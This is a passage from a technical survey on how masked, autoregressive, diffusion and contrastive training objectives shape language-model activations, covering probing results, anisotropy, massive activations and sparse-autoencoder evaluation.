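The results for random classes also suggest that the probes' accuracy partly reflects what the probes themselves learned. In the smaller four- and eight-layer versions of the network, training on random targets gave about 86% for tense, the same as word prediction. Random classes have nothing to do with tense, so an MLP probe can apparently work out the tense from fairly raw information about which words a sentence contains. The 12-layer model trained on random classes scored only 72%, possibly because its learning rate was a twentieth of the one used for word prediction.

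The objective mattered more for detecting changes in word order and odd words. Accuracy at detecting swapped neighbours was highest in the model trained to detect moved words, which is almost the same task. Accuracy at detecting a replaced noun or verb fell steadily as the training target carried less information about the hidden word, probably because spotting an odd word requires finer distinctions than predicting one of five classes. Training can also remove information. With word prediction, accuracy for sentence length fell from 96% in the second layer to 74% in the last, while with random targets it stayed above 92% throughout.

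Alajrami and Aletras suggest that data and model size may matter more than the objective. They varied model size but trained every model on the same text, so their experiment can't show how much the data matter.

### Dimensions reserved for the mask token

Masked language models are trained on text containing mask tokens, the placeholders for hidden words, but researchers usually probe them with text that contains none. This mismatch affects every concept at once. Meng, Krishnan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Deficiency in Masked Language Modeling*, found that these models use some dimensions only for mask tokens, leaving fewer for ordinary words.

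They ran about five million tokens of text through RoBERTa-base, a close relative of BERT, first with 15% of the tokens masked and then with none. At each layer they computed the effective rank, the smallest number $k$ of perpendicular directions that account for 90% of the total squared size of the activations:

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2 + \dots + \sigma_d^2} \ge 0.9$$

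Here $\sigma_i$ measures the size of the activations along the $i$th direction. If the squared values are 6, 3, 0.5 and 0.5, the first two make up 90% of the total and the effective rank is 2. In RoBERTa, the effective rank was lower without mask tokens in almost every layer, and the gap was larger in deeper layers.

At the input, all mask tokens have the same vector except for their position encoding, so together they span few dimensions. By the last layer, their activations must produce a different set of word probabilities for each masked position, which takes many dimensions. The activations must therefore come to span more dimensions as they pass through the network.

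Meng and colleagues prove that mask tokens can't do this while staying within the space that ordinary tokens occupy. They assume the opposite and consider attention alone, which mixes activations from different positions. Let $R^l$ measure how far the ordinary tokens' activations at layer $l$ are from being identical. Then

$$R^{l} \le 4\epsilon\,\big(R^{l-1}\big)^3$$

where $\epsilon$ depends on the network's weights. If $4\epsilon$ is 1 and $R$ starts at 0.5, it is at most 0.125 after one layer and 0.002 after two. The ordinary tokens would soon be almost identical, and the mask tokens, confined to the same space, would have only one dimension left. This contradicts the requirement that they gain dimensions, so at some layer they must occupy directions outside the ordinary tokens' space.

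The proof leaves out the MLPs and the residual connections. Residual connections counteract this kind of shrinking by adding each token's own vector back in at every layer, so the measurements on RoBERTa are better evidence than the theorem.

Meng and colleagues also tested a remedy called MAE-LM. As in the image model MAE, the main network receives only the visible tokens, and a small decoder adds the mask tokens afterwards. The representations of ordinary tokens then used more of the available dimensions, and results after fine-tuning improved on two standard sets of language tasks. In the image model, feeding mask tokens to the main network had also made linear probes less accurate. The unused dimensions thus result from how models like BERT handle hidden tokens, and a model can be trained with a masked objective without leaving those dimensions unused.

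The log-odds argument for concept directions covers only activations from which the model makes a prediction. In an autoregressive model, that includes every token. BERT's training selects 15% of tokens for prediction and leaves a tenth of those unchanged, so only 1.5% of all tokens both appear in their original form and have the loss applied directly to their activations. Researchers who probe BERT on ordinary text are therefore reading activations that the loss shaped mostly indirectly, through their usefulness to nearby mask tokens. Meng and colleagues did not examine whether having fewer dimensions harms the representation of any concepts, or which ones.

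### Compression in the middle layers

Autoregressive models also use fewer dimensions at times, but in the middle of the network. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the tokens of a single text spread out at each layer. They calculated each perpendicular direction's share $p_i$ of the total squared size of the activations, and from these shares the entropy

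$$S = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With four equal shares, the entropy is 1.39. If one direction has 97% and three others have 1% each, it is 0.17.

In Pythia-410M, an autoregressive model, the entropy drops sharply in the middle layers and then recovers, while BERT's stays high throughout. The dip deepens as Pythia trains and is more pronounced in larger Pythia models. Skean and colleagues tested image transformers to find out whether the dip comes from the training objective or from something particular to text. AIM, which predicts the patches of an image one after another, has the same dip, but BEiT, MAE, DINOv2 and a transformer trained on class labels don't. In AIM, the middle layers also gave the best image classification, while in the other four models classification kept improving up to the last layer.

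Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the compression, whatever the type of data. The comparison with images makes this plausible, but the models were not matched in size or training data, and AIM restricts attention to earlier patches as well as predicting later ones. Mamba fits the claim less well, because it is also an autoregressive language model but has a different architecture and much flatter entropy than Pythia. Within Pythia's layers, entropy drops mainly where the residual connection adds a component's output to the running sum. Autoregressive training therefore seems to produce a large drop in entropy only with a particular architecture.

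Entropy can be low even when the model encodes just as many concepts. Because the shares depend on squared size, one token with an unusually large activation can lower the entropy while the others remain spread out. A large component common to all tokens has the same effect. Such components are one source of anisotropy, which is stronger in GPT-2 than in BERT.

The choice of layer still matters when comparing objectives. Skean and colleagues used activations to classify, group or rank texts in 32 tasks, and found that some middle layer nearly always beat the last one, by 2% to 16% on average. This was true of BERT as well as Pythia and Mamba, so the advantage of middle layers doesn't depend on a deep dip in entropy.

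### Matched encoders and decoders

Researchers often call masked models encoders and autoregressive ones decoders. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues ran the largest matched comparison. They trained 38 models with 210 million to 1 billion parameters, using up to 100 billion tokens in the first round of training, and then fine-tuned each model with two-sided attention.

Masked pretraining gave better results than autoregressive pretraining for classifying sentences and, by the widest margin, for finding the answer to a question in a passage. Autoregressive pretraining was as good for labelling individual words, such as names of people and places, and clearly better at 610 million parameters. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that this task depends less on context from both sides. Autoregressive models also learned faster, leading on sentence classification and question answering for roughly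 the first 10,000 of 42,000 steps, so a comparison stopped early would have favoured them.

With the total number of steps fixed, models trained on next-token prediction for the first quarter of the steps and masked prediction for the rest outperformed models trained only on masked prediction. Masked training also helped more when it continued from a finished autoregressive model than from a finished masked one.

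*Seq vs Seq* (2025) reports a less favourable result for switching objectives, using Ettin, a family of paired encoders and decoders with the same data, architecture and training recipe. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, an encoder with 400 million parameters beat a decoder with 1 billion, even after the decoder had received extra masked training. Decoders likewise beat encoders at generating text, even after the encoders had received extra autoregressive training. Both studies used about 50 billion tokens for the extra training, but Ettin's models had trained for much longer beforehand, which may have made them harder to change.

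As with the image models, scores after fine-tuning don't show which concepts the model represented linearly beforehand. The Ettin pairs would suit a direct test of concept directions, but research on them has focused on what the models get right. *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax* (2026), for instance, tests whether they understand phrases such as "let alone", which rank one thing above another. Early in training, an Ettin encoder and decoder both improved suddenly on plausible examples but not on implausible ones, which suggests that both relied on general knowledge at that stage, despite their different objectives.

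*What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring the geometry of the activations. The study used InfoNCE to train matched encoders and decoders as sentence embedders, models that give each sentence a single vector. The decoders switched to two-sided attention for this stage. The tests then compared the vectors by cosine similarity or used them with the network frozen. The table gives average scores out of 100 for the matched pairs, which had already trained on 10 or 20 billion tokens, and for a third model, which had already trained on about 10 trillion.

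| Language and size | Masked | Autoregressive | Autoregressive, 10 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, 0.5 billion | 62.1 | 57.1 | 62.8 |
| Japanese, 1 billion | 63.5 | 61.5 | 66.4 |
| English, 0.5 billion | 53.7 | 52.1 | 56.5 |
| English, 1 billion | 54.8 | 52.9 | 57.6 |

The masked model scored 1.5 to 4.9 points higher in every matched comparison, but the autoregressive model scored higher when it had more pretraining. The gap between the smaller English models also narrowed from 2.1 to 1.5 points during pretraining. The encoders and decoders differed in some details of their layers, so Okada and colleagues tried two other decoder designs. These still scored 1.0 and 1.9 points below the encoder, which makes the objective the more likely cause of the gap.

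In the larger English model with 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, the correlation between cosines and human ratings of sentence similarity rose from 0.39 to 0.84 in the first 100 steps of contrastive training. That is too fast for the model to have learned what sentences mean, so most of the information must already have been in its representations, in an arrangement that the cosine didn't reflect.

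### Giving an autoregressive model two-sided attention

Autoregressive training and the one-sided attention that normally accompanies it have separate effects on what a token's activation contains. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied versions of Llama that other researchers had converted in stages. The first stage allowed attention in both directions and trained the model to recover masked tokens. The second added contrastive training on sentences, either with labelled pairs or with two slightly different encodings of the same sentence.

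Feng and colleagues used five-word sentences of the form "the", subject, verb, "the", object. They trained probes on the last-layer activation of each word to predict whether the subject was animate. Their main results come from MLP probes, but they also tested linear ones, with these results for the version with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Model | First "the" | Subject | Verb | Second "the" | Object |
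|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 54.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 95.9% |
| Two-sided attention | 97.9% | 98.3% | 91.2% | 82.3% | 76.5% |
| Contrastive, unlabelled | 99.5% | 100% | 96.1% | 94.7% | 96.2% |
| Contrastive, labelled | 97.0% | 100% | 99.0% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| BERT-large | 94.4% | 99.7% | 96.1% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

The original Llama can't encode the subject's animacy at the first word, because the subject hasn't appeared yet. Two-sided attention removes that limit but makes animacy harder to read from later words. Accuracy fell less in a version with 7 billion parameters, from 97.7% to 93.6% at the object. Contrastive training recovered most of the lost accuracy. One likely reason is that its training objective compares averages over all the words in a sentence, which encourages the model to encode information about the whole sentence at each word.

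Contrastive training also made cosines a better indicator of word sense. A classifier had to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, using only the cosine between the word's two activations. Its accuracy was 54% for the smaller Llama, 64% for the same model after contrastive training with labels, and 66% for BERT-large. The test had only 280 pairs, so the difference between 64% and 66% could be due to chance.

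Another test compares linear and non-linear probes on the same activations. The probes predict how strongly people associate a word in context with vision, hearing and nine other kinds of sensation or action. The figures are average correlations with people's ratings.

| Model | Numbers per activation | Linear probe | MLP probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 768 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| BERT-large | 1,024 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
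| Llama, 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4,096 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

Overfitting may explain why the masked models needed a non-linear probe for these ratings while the autoregressive models appeared to encode them linearly. Feng and colleagues had only 358 sentences for training. An ordinary linear fit is least reliable when the number of weights is close to the number of examples, and BERT-base, with 768 weights, comes closest. The linear scores rise with the size of the activation, as they would if overfitting were the cause. The models also differ in age, size and training data. A fair test would use matched models, such as the Ettin pairs, and far more examples.

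These experiments suggest that tense, grammatical number and the animacy of a word the model has already processed can be recovered under very different objectives, probably because they help with almost any prediction about text. Word order, the oddness of a single word and the meaning of a whole sentence seem to depend more on the objective. Properties of later words depend on the direction of attention, so we can infer little about an autoregressive model's loss from their absence in its activations. Only some of this evidence comes from linear probes, and none of the studies measured parallelism, so the evidence is more about what the activations contain than whether each concept has a single direction.

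### Masked diffusion models

Diffusion language models generate text with a masked objective. They start from a row of mask tokens and fill it in over many steps. In training, a random share $t$ of the tokens is hidden, anywhere from almost none to all of them, and the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{t}\sum_{i \in M} \log p(x_i \mid x_{\text{visible}})$$

In a text of 100 tokens, $t = 0.1$ hides about 10 tokens and multiplies each loss term by 10, while $t = 0.5$ hides about 50 and multiplies each by 2, so the total weight is about 100 in both cases. The prediction again uses a softmax, so the log-odds argument applies at the hidden positions. Unlike BERT, the diffusion model uses any dimensions reserved for mask tokens when it generates text.

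Vicentino (2026), in *Autoregressive vs. Masked Diffusion Language Models*, trained one model of each kind on 50 million tokens of simple children's stories, for the same number of steps. The autoregressive model's loss on new text was lowest at step 14,000 and then rose, a sign of overfitting, while the diffusion model was still improving when training ended at step 20,000. Only 3% of the autoregressive model's stories had a unique five-word opening, compared with 93% of the diffusion model's. Some of that difference may come from the generation settings, since only the diffusion model had a repetition penalty. The diffusion model also had 32% more parameters, and each model was trained only once. Vicentino did not examine activations, but the learning curves matter for studies that compare them, because models stopped at the same step may be at different stages of learning.

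*A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs* (2026) finds that in models trained with diffusion from the start, different tokens have very similar activations in the early layers, and much of what these layers compute is redundant. These models' activations also depend less on the most recent tokens than those of autoregressive models do.

In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. In a diffusion model, a visible position holds a known token, while a masked one holds a guess that changes as the text fills in, so they trained separate SAEs for the two kinds of position. Each SAE had about 16,000 features, and they trained SAEs at six layers of each model. They then asked a language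 model to describe each feature from the tokens that activated it most, and a second one to predict from the description which other texts would activate the feature. They conclude that people can understand many of the features.

Replacing a model's activations with an SAE's reconstruction normally raises the model's loss, because the reconstruction omits some information. In the early layers of the diffusion models, a reconstruction from only a few features lowered the loss instead. This effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. The drop in loss is consistent with the redundancy found in the early layers, but Wang and colleagues don't establish its cause.

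They also steered each model with single features. Their score adds the increase in the intended concept to 0.3 times the change in fluency, so a loss of fluency lowers the score. The table compares Dream with Qwen, the model whose weights Dream was initialized from.

| Layer (of 28) | Qwen | Dream, masked-position SAE | Dream, visible-position SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
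| 10 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Dream usually scores higher, but not necessarily because its concepts are more linear. In the first layer, the concept itself increased slightly more in Qwen (0.16) than in Dream (0.13 and 0.14), and Dream scored higher because its text stayed more fluent. Dream also received the feature at all positions in each of 30 denoising steps, so every part of the text could be corrected repeatedly. The gap at layer 27 is harder to dismiss, because the concept rose by about 0.3 in Dream and only 0.03 in Qwen.

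Wang and colleagues did not match features between the two kinds of model, or between the SAEs for masked and visible positions, so it is unknown whether a concept has the same direction before and after its token appears. They found that the SAEs for masked positions still work after instruction tuning in every layer they tested except the deepest.

A probe for a concept in a diffusion model might give different answers at different steps. In an autoregressive model, a token's activation is final once the model has computed it, because later tokens can't influence it. In the diffusion model Dream, however, features in the deep layers kept changing after a token had been filled in, and the amount of change depended on the order of filling. When Dream first filled in the positions it was most certain about, its features at masked positions changed a lot early on before settling, and it solved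 56% to 59% of a set of school mathematics problems. With a random order, its features changed less and it solved 8%.

In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models*, Lu (2026) applied linear probes to the last layer of LLaDA, a diffusion language model, as it filled in short passages with 40% of their tokens hidden. The probes identified a missing word's part of speech 57.9% of the time at the first of 32 denoising steps and 60.2% at the last. For broad categories of meaning, accuracy rose from 59.8% to 62.3%. Most of the information the probes could read was therefore available before the model had filled in any tokens.

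Accuracy for the exact word was much lower, rising from 13.4% to 15.5%, and Lu describes general properties as easier to recover than specific words. But the probe was trained on only 1,000 short sequences, and a third of the words in the test never appeared in them. The model's own output layer, which is also a linear map, was right about 30% to 60% of the time, depending on when its prediction settled. So the exact word was more linearly readable than the probe's accuracy indicated. Lu did not run the same probes on an autoregressive model.

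## Anisotropy: its causes and its effect on measurements of concepts

Anisotropy is the tendency of a model's activations to point in similar directions. It makes cosines hard to interpret, and many measurements of concept geometry are cosines. Researchers usually measure anisotropy by averaging the cosine between the activations of random pairs of tokens from unrelated texts. An average near 0 means the activations spread over all directions, and an average near 1 means they lie in a narrow cone.

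A vector common to all activations is enough to produce such a cone. Suppose each activation is the sum of a shared vector $m$ of length 3 and an individual part $u$ of length 1. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular, so for two random tokens

$$\cos = \frac{(m+u_1)\cdot(m+u_2)}{\lVert m+u_1\rVert\,\lVert m+u_2\rVert} \approx \frac{9}{9+1} = 0.9$$

Centring, which means subtracting the average activation from every activation, removes $m$ and reduces the mean cosine to about 0.

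### What a shared vector changes

A linear probe with weights $w$ and offset $b$ gives each activation the score

$$w\cdot(m+u) + b = w\cdot u + (b + w\cdot m)$$

The shared vector $m$ adds the same number to every score, and the probe can cancel it by adjusting its offset, so the best probe is exactly as accurate as it would be without $m$. Concept directions don't change either, because $m$ drops out when researchers subtract one group's mean activation from another's. This kind of anisotropy therefore doesn't affect linear readability, but it does distort measurements on raw activations, such as the cosine similarity between two words' activations.

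Centring doesn't remove a second kind of anisotropy, in which activations vary much more along one direction than along any other. Suppose one token in 100 has an extra component of length 100 along a fixed direction, and all other variance totals 1. The variance along that direction is 0.01 × 0.99 × 100² = 99, or 99% of the total. The direction along which centred activations vary most is their first principal component, or PC1.

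The mean cosine doesn't reveal this problem, because a random pair rarely contains two of the unusual tokens. Centring makes the cosines worse. The average activation has a component of 1 along PC1, so subtracting it gives every ordinary token a component of −1 there and raises the cosine between two ordinary tokens from 0 to 1/(1+1) = 0.5. The unusual tokens can also distort concept directions. If they make up 2% of the tokens in one group of texts and 1% in the other, the difference between the group means gains a component of length 1 along PC1. This can happen with any concept, so unrelated concepts may appear to share a direction.

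### Early comparisons of language models

Anisotropy became a standard concern after *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) compared BERT and GPT-2 with ELMo, an older recurrent model that reads text in both directions. All three models were anisotropic in every layer above the input. In GPT-2, the mean cosine similarity between random words was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in layer 12.

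Ethayarajh recommended subtracting the mean cosine between random words' activations from other cosines before interpreting them. For example, if a word's activations in different sentences have an average cosine of 0.95 and those of random words average 0.99, the word's activations are less alike than those of unrelated words, even though 0.95 seems high on its own.

GPT-2's much higher values might suggest that next-token prediction causes anisotropy. Bihani and Rayz (2021) drew a similar conclusion in *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)* from four models with 12 layers and 768 numbers per activation. GPT-2 and XLNet, which predicts tokens in shuffled orders, were more anisotropic than BERT and ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words. The top ten principal components held up to 97% of the variance in GPT-2 but 17% to 24% in BERT.

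Bihani and Rayz attribute the difference to learning from context on one side only. XLNet fits this explanation poorly, because its shuffled orders let it learn from both sides over the course of training. The mean cosine can also miss clustering. ELECTRA's activations form several dense clusters, but these lie far enough apart to keep the average low. The four models differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of the objective, so later work looked for specific causes.

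### Rare tokens and the softmax

One proposed cause is the softmax loss. In *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, Gao, He and colleagues (2019) studied models that use the same table of vectors for input and output tokens, a common design called weight tying. They found that most word vectors ended up in a narrow cone.

The gradient of the loss suggests why. When token $y$ is not the right answer, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes its output vector by

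$$-\eta\, p(y \mid x)\, f(x)$$

where $f(x)$ is the last-layer activation. This pushes the vector away from the current activation. A common token also gets pulled towards the activations that precede it, but a token that never appears only gets pushed. If the activations share a component $m$, the vectors of all unused tokens drift along $-m$ together. With weight tying, they are the model's input vectors too.

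*Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2021) supports this account with an experiment that trained a six-layer transformer on Wikipedia text and froze the vectors of rare tokens for part of the training. While they were frozen, the vectors as a whole were more evenly spread, and the model predicted frequent tokens better. As soon as the rare vectors began to train, they bunched together, and then the frequent ones did too.

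In current models, the vectors of unused tokens have drifted together much more than those of the tokens the models use. Google's Gemma 3 models have 99 tokens that never appear in text. *To See the Unseen* (2026) measured the cosines between these tokens' vectors in four models and found averages of 0.78, 0.33, 0.23 and 0.24, from the smallest model to the largest. For 100 randomly chosen tokens, the averages were between 0.01 and 0.09.

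Masked training may weaken the influence of word frequency on how much tokens' input vectors move during training. In *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tracked how far each token's vector moved around its average position. In two families of autoregressive models, frequent tokens moved less, with a correlation of about −0.5 between movement and the logarithm of frequency. In two masked EuroBERT models, the correlations were −0.2 and 0.1. Bernas and colleagues suggest that the difference could be due to the masked loss or to EuroBERT's training data, which balance several languages.

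Training settings also affect the geometry of the output vectors. Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, trained 108 small autoregressive models on the same collection of text. Larger batches made the output vectors use more dimensions. Weight decay keeps weights small, and lowering it made the vectors use fewer dimensions. Among models of one size with nearly the same loss, the effective number of dimensions ranged from about 40% to 80% of the maximum. The last-layer activations varied much less. Two models with different objectives could therefore differ in output-vector geometry only because they were trained with different batch sizes.

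### Attention as a cause

Some models without rare tokens are also anisotropic, so rare tokens can't be the only cause. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) found that language models that read and predict single characters or bytes were at least as anisotropic as models that use ordinary tokens. In three speech models, the mean cosine was at least 0.2 in every layer. Of four image transformers, two were anisotropic in some layers and two had low mean cosines throughout. Most of the convolutional networks tested were close to isotropic.

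They also studied a transformer block with random weights, to rule out any effect of training. Its outputs always had a slightly higher mean cosine similarity than its inputs. When they added the same vector to every input, each token put more of its attention on a few others.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. An attention head computes a query vector for the token that is looking and a key vector for each token it could look at, and their dot product decides how much attention each one gets. Write each query as an average $\bar q$ plus an individual part $q_i$, and each key as $\bar k + k_j$. The score is then

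$$\bar q\cdot\bar k + q_i\cdot\bar k + \bar q\cdot k_j + q_i\cdot k_j$$

The first two terms are the same for every key, so the softmax cancels them. The third shifts every token's attention toward the same keys, and it grows as a shared input vector makes $\bar q$ longer. A network that benefits from sharp attention could therefore learn a shared vector to produce it.

In a version of BERT with saved checkpoints, the average query and key drifted along a common axis during training while attention sharpened. Godey and colleagues did not test whether attention would stay diffuse if the drift were prevented, so this part of their evidence is correlational.

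A comparison with models that don't use attention is more informative. State-space models such as Mamba carry information forward in a running summary of the text. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared two of these models with two transformers, Pythia-1.4B and Falcon-7B, using about 500,000 activations per layer. The first principal component (PC1) accounted for a much larger share of the variance in the transformers. In Jamba2, which has both attention and Mamba layers, PC1's share jumped after each attention layer and shrank over the Mamba layers that followed.

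These differences can't come from the objective, because all five models predict the next token. The pattern inside Jamba2 suggests they come from attention. The result also helps explain why Skean and colleagues found flatter entropy in Mamba than in Pythia.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz then trained linear probes for facts such as a person's occupation, limiting how many directions each probe could use. Probes with the same limit had similar accuracy in both architectures. Removing the top principal components also reduced accuracy about equally in both, even though the first component was far more dominant in the transformers. This is good evidence that anisotropy is a poor predictor of which facts are linearly readable in real models, too.

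### Massive activations

Much of the anisotropy in the middle layers of transformers comes from a few very large numbers in the activations. If 767 of an activation's 768 numbers are randomly 1 or −1 and the last is always 30, the cosine between two activations is about 900/(900 + 767), or 0.54, all of it due to the last number.

Researchers call such values massive activations. They often occur at only a few positions, especially the first token. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) review earlier work that traced massive activations to MLPs in early layers and linked them to attention sinks, which are tokens that attract attention regardless of their content. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a sink is useful when no other token is relevant.

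Architecture also contributes to anisotropy. In GPT-2 Small, the first token's activation vector suddenly becomes very long at layer 2 and shrinks back in the last layers. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* reports that this growth disappears in versions of GPT-2 without layer normalisation, the step that rescales activations before they enter each component.

Image models also have massive activations. Delisle and Tan found that in a middle layer of DINOv2, a self-distilled model, the first principal component accounted for 96.2% of the variance among patches. Adding registers, extra tokens where the network can store intermediate results, cut this to about 4%. DINOv2 isn't trained to predict the next token, so that objective isn't required for one direction to dominate.

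The Pythia models are a partial exception to this pattern, because their anisotropy depends on the layer. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found that the larger ones have isotropic embedding spaces, and they attribute this to the final layer normalisation. But Delisle and Tan found that PC1 held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 of Pythia-1.4B and only 11% at the last layer. GPT-2's last layer is extremely anisotropic by the mean cosine, so the last layers of two autoregressive transformers can differ greatly in anisotropy. Probes and steering vectors often work best in the middle layers, where Pythia is far from isotropic.

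### Why contrastive training spreads vectors out

Contrastive training is the one common objective that directly penalises a shared vector. The InfoNCE loss, with $c_0$ for the cosine between an item and its match and $c_1$ to $c_K$ for its cosines with the negatives, splits into two terms:

$$L = -\frac{c_0}{\tau} + \ln\left(e^{c_0/\tau} + e^{c_1/\tau} + \dots + e^{c_K/\tau}\right)$$

The first falls as matching vectors move closer together, which is called alignment. The second falls as vectors move apart, and with many negatives it favours an even spread over all directions, which is called uniformity.

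Suppose an item has a cosine of 0.8 with its match and 0 with two negatives. At a temperature of 0.5, the loss is 0.34. Adding the shared vector of length 3 from the first example raises these cosines to 0.98 and 0.9, and the loss rises to 0.99, close to the 1.10 that guessing would give. Training can lower the loss again by shrinking the shared vector.

Next-token prediction has no such penalty. Adding the same vector to every output vector changes all scores equally, so the probabilities stay the same. A shared vector $m$ in the activations can even be useful, because it adds $m\cdot g(y)$ to the score of token $y$ in every context, which lets the model raise the scores of common tokens. This is less useful under InfoNCE, because the optimal score subtracts $\log p(y)$ when the negatives are a random sample of the same data.

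The uniformity term applies only to the vectors in the loss. Its effect may not carry over to earlier layers, including those that researchers keep after discarding the top of a contrastive image model. Self-distillation has no uniformity term because it uses no negative examples.

Text embedding models mostly behave as this argument predicts. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, compared 19 models and 19 similarity measures. Nine models, nearly all of them plain language models, had a single dimension that held more than 1% of the variance. In these nine, comparing the rank order of the numbers in two vectors matched human judgements better than cosine did, increasing the correlation by 0.053. In the other ten, mostly contrastive models, no alternative was meaningfully better than cosine.

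The two exceptions were E5-Mistral, which had one dominant dimension despite its contrastive training, and a multilingual version of BERT, which had no dominant dimension even without contrastive training. In both, the best measure depended on the geometry rather than the training objective. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions from the anisotropic models, cosine recovered most of its lost accuracy. This fits the rapid improvement that Okada and colleagues saw in the first 100 steps of contrastive training.

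Raw cosines can thus differ between a contrastive and a predictive model because the models differ in anisotropy rather than in the concepts they represent.

### An example with emotion vectors

Subtracting a reference activation removes the shared vector but can introduce a new one. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) computed vectors for 20 emotions by averaging a model's activations for each emotion and subtracting its average activation for neutral text. Even the vectors for opposite emotions had positive cosines. In SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), the cosine was 0.32 between happy and sad and averaged 0.36 over all pairs. Jeong concluded that the emotion vectors were well separated because activations for neutral sentences had a higher mean cosine, 0.81.

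The two figures aren't comparable if the second comes from raw activations, which still contain the shared vector $m$. A better baseline accounts for subtracting the neutral average. If the emotion averages are $m + u_i$ and the neutral average is $m + u_0$, the emotion vectors are $u_i - u_0$. When all the $u$ vectors are orthogonal and equally long, any two emotion vectors have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain $-u_0$. Positive cosines between opposite emotions could therefore come from subtracting the neutral average. Subtracting the average over all 20 emotions instead would largely avoid this.

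The size of a steering effect is also hard to compare between models. Adding the "happy" vector raised the activation along that direction by 16 in a Llama model and by 7,591 in Gemma 3. Jeong attributes the gap mostly to anisotropy, since random activations in a Gemma 3 model have a mean cosine similarity of 0.99. However, the method multiplies each steering vector by the length of the model's activations, so a model with longer activations receives a larger steering vector.

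### How one direction distorts sparse autoencoders

Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how much of the activations' variance it explains and how much worse the model's predictions get when they remove one feature. According to Delisle and Tan, both measures are misleading when the activations' first principal component (PC1) dominates the variance. They trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten language models, allowing 64 active features per token. PC1 accounted for about 70% to 99.9% of the variance in these layers.

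Let $w$ be PC1's share of the variance. The share that an SAE leaves unexplained is a weighted average of its error along PC1 and its error in all other directions:

$$E_{\text{total}} = w\,E_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w)\,E_{\text{rest}}$$

The SAEs reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero and

$$E_{\text{rest}} \approx \frac{E_{\text{total}}}{1-w}$$

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.9989, so the true error outside PC1 is about 890 times the reported error. An SAE that explained 99.96% of the total variance missed 33% of the variance outside PC1. In the table, "recurring" is the share of the 50 most important features that reappear in a second SAE trained from a different random start.

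| Model | PC1's share of variance | Unexplained, total | Unexplained outside PC1 | Recurring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 6% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 5.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 39.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% | 6% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 92% |

Qwen's SAE scores best of the five on the usual measure, and Gemma's scores worst. When PC1 is excluded, Qwen's scores worst and Gemma's scores second best, after GPT-2's. The same distortion could affect comparisons between training objectives, including the earlier one between autoregressive and diffusion models, which used Qwen-2.5-7B as one of its autoregressive models.

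In the last column, about 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important features failed to recur, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. This result is stranger than the others because important features ought to be the easiest to find again.

This happens because an SAE can build PC1 from many different sets of features. Suppose PC1 is the first axis of a three-dimensional space. One SAE might use the features (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0), which sum to (1, 0, 0). Another might use (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which have the same sum. Both pairs reconstruct PC1 perfectly, but the cosine between a feature from one SAE and a feature from the other is only 0.25, well below the 0.7 that Delisle and Tan require for a match.

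These features also look more important than they are. If an activation is 100 units long along PC1, removing the first feature leaves (50, −87, 0). Half the PC1 component remains, but an error of 87 appears in a direction where the activation was zero, because the second feature's component in that direction is no longer cancelled. Removing only the part of each top feature that lay outside PC1 reproduced 88% to 100% of the damage in four models. Features of this kind made up about 1% of each dictionary, but in the worst cases they filled most of the top 50.

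The type of SAE matters too. In the example, the two features need a total activation of 200 to produce a component of 100 along PC1, while a single feature in that direction needs only 100. An SAE with a penalty on total activation should therefore learn the single feature. In GPT-2, adding such a penalty raised the share of recurring top features from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in reconstruction error.

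### Correcting for the dominant direction

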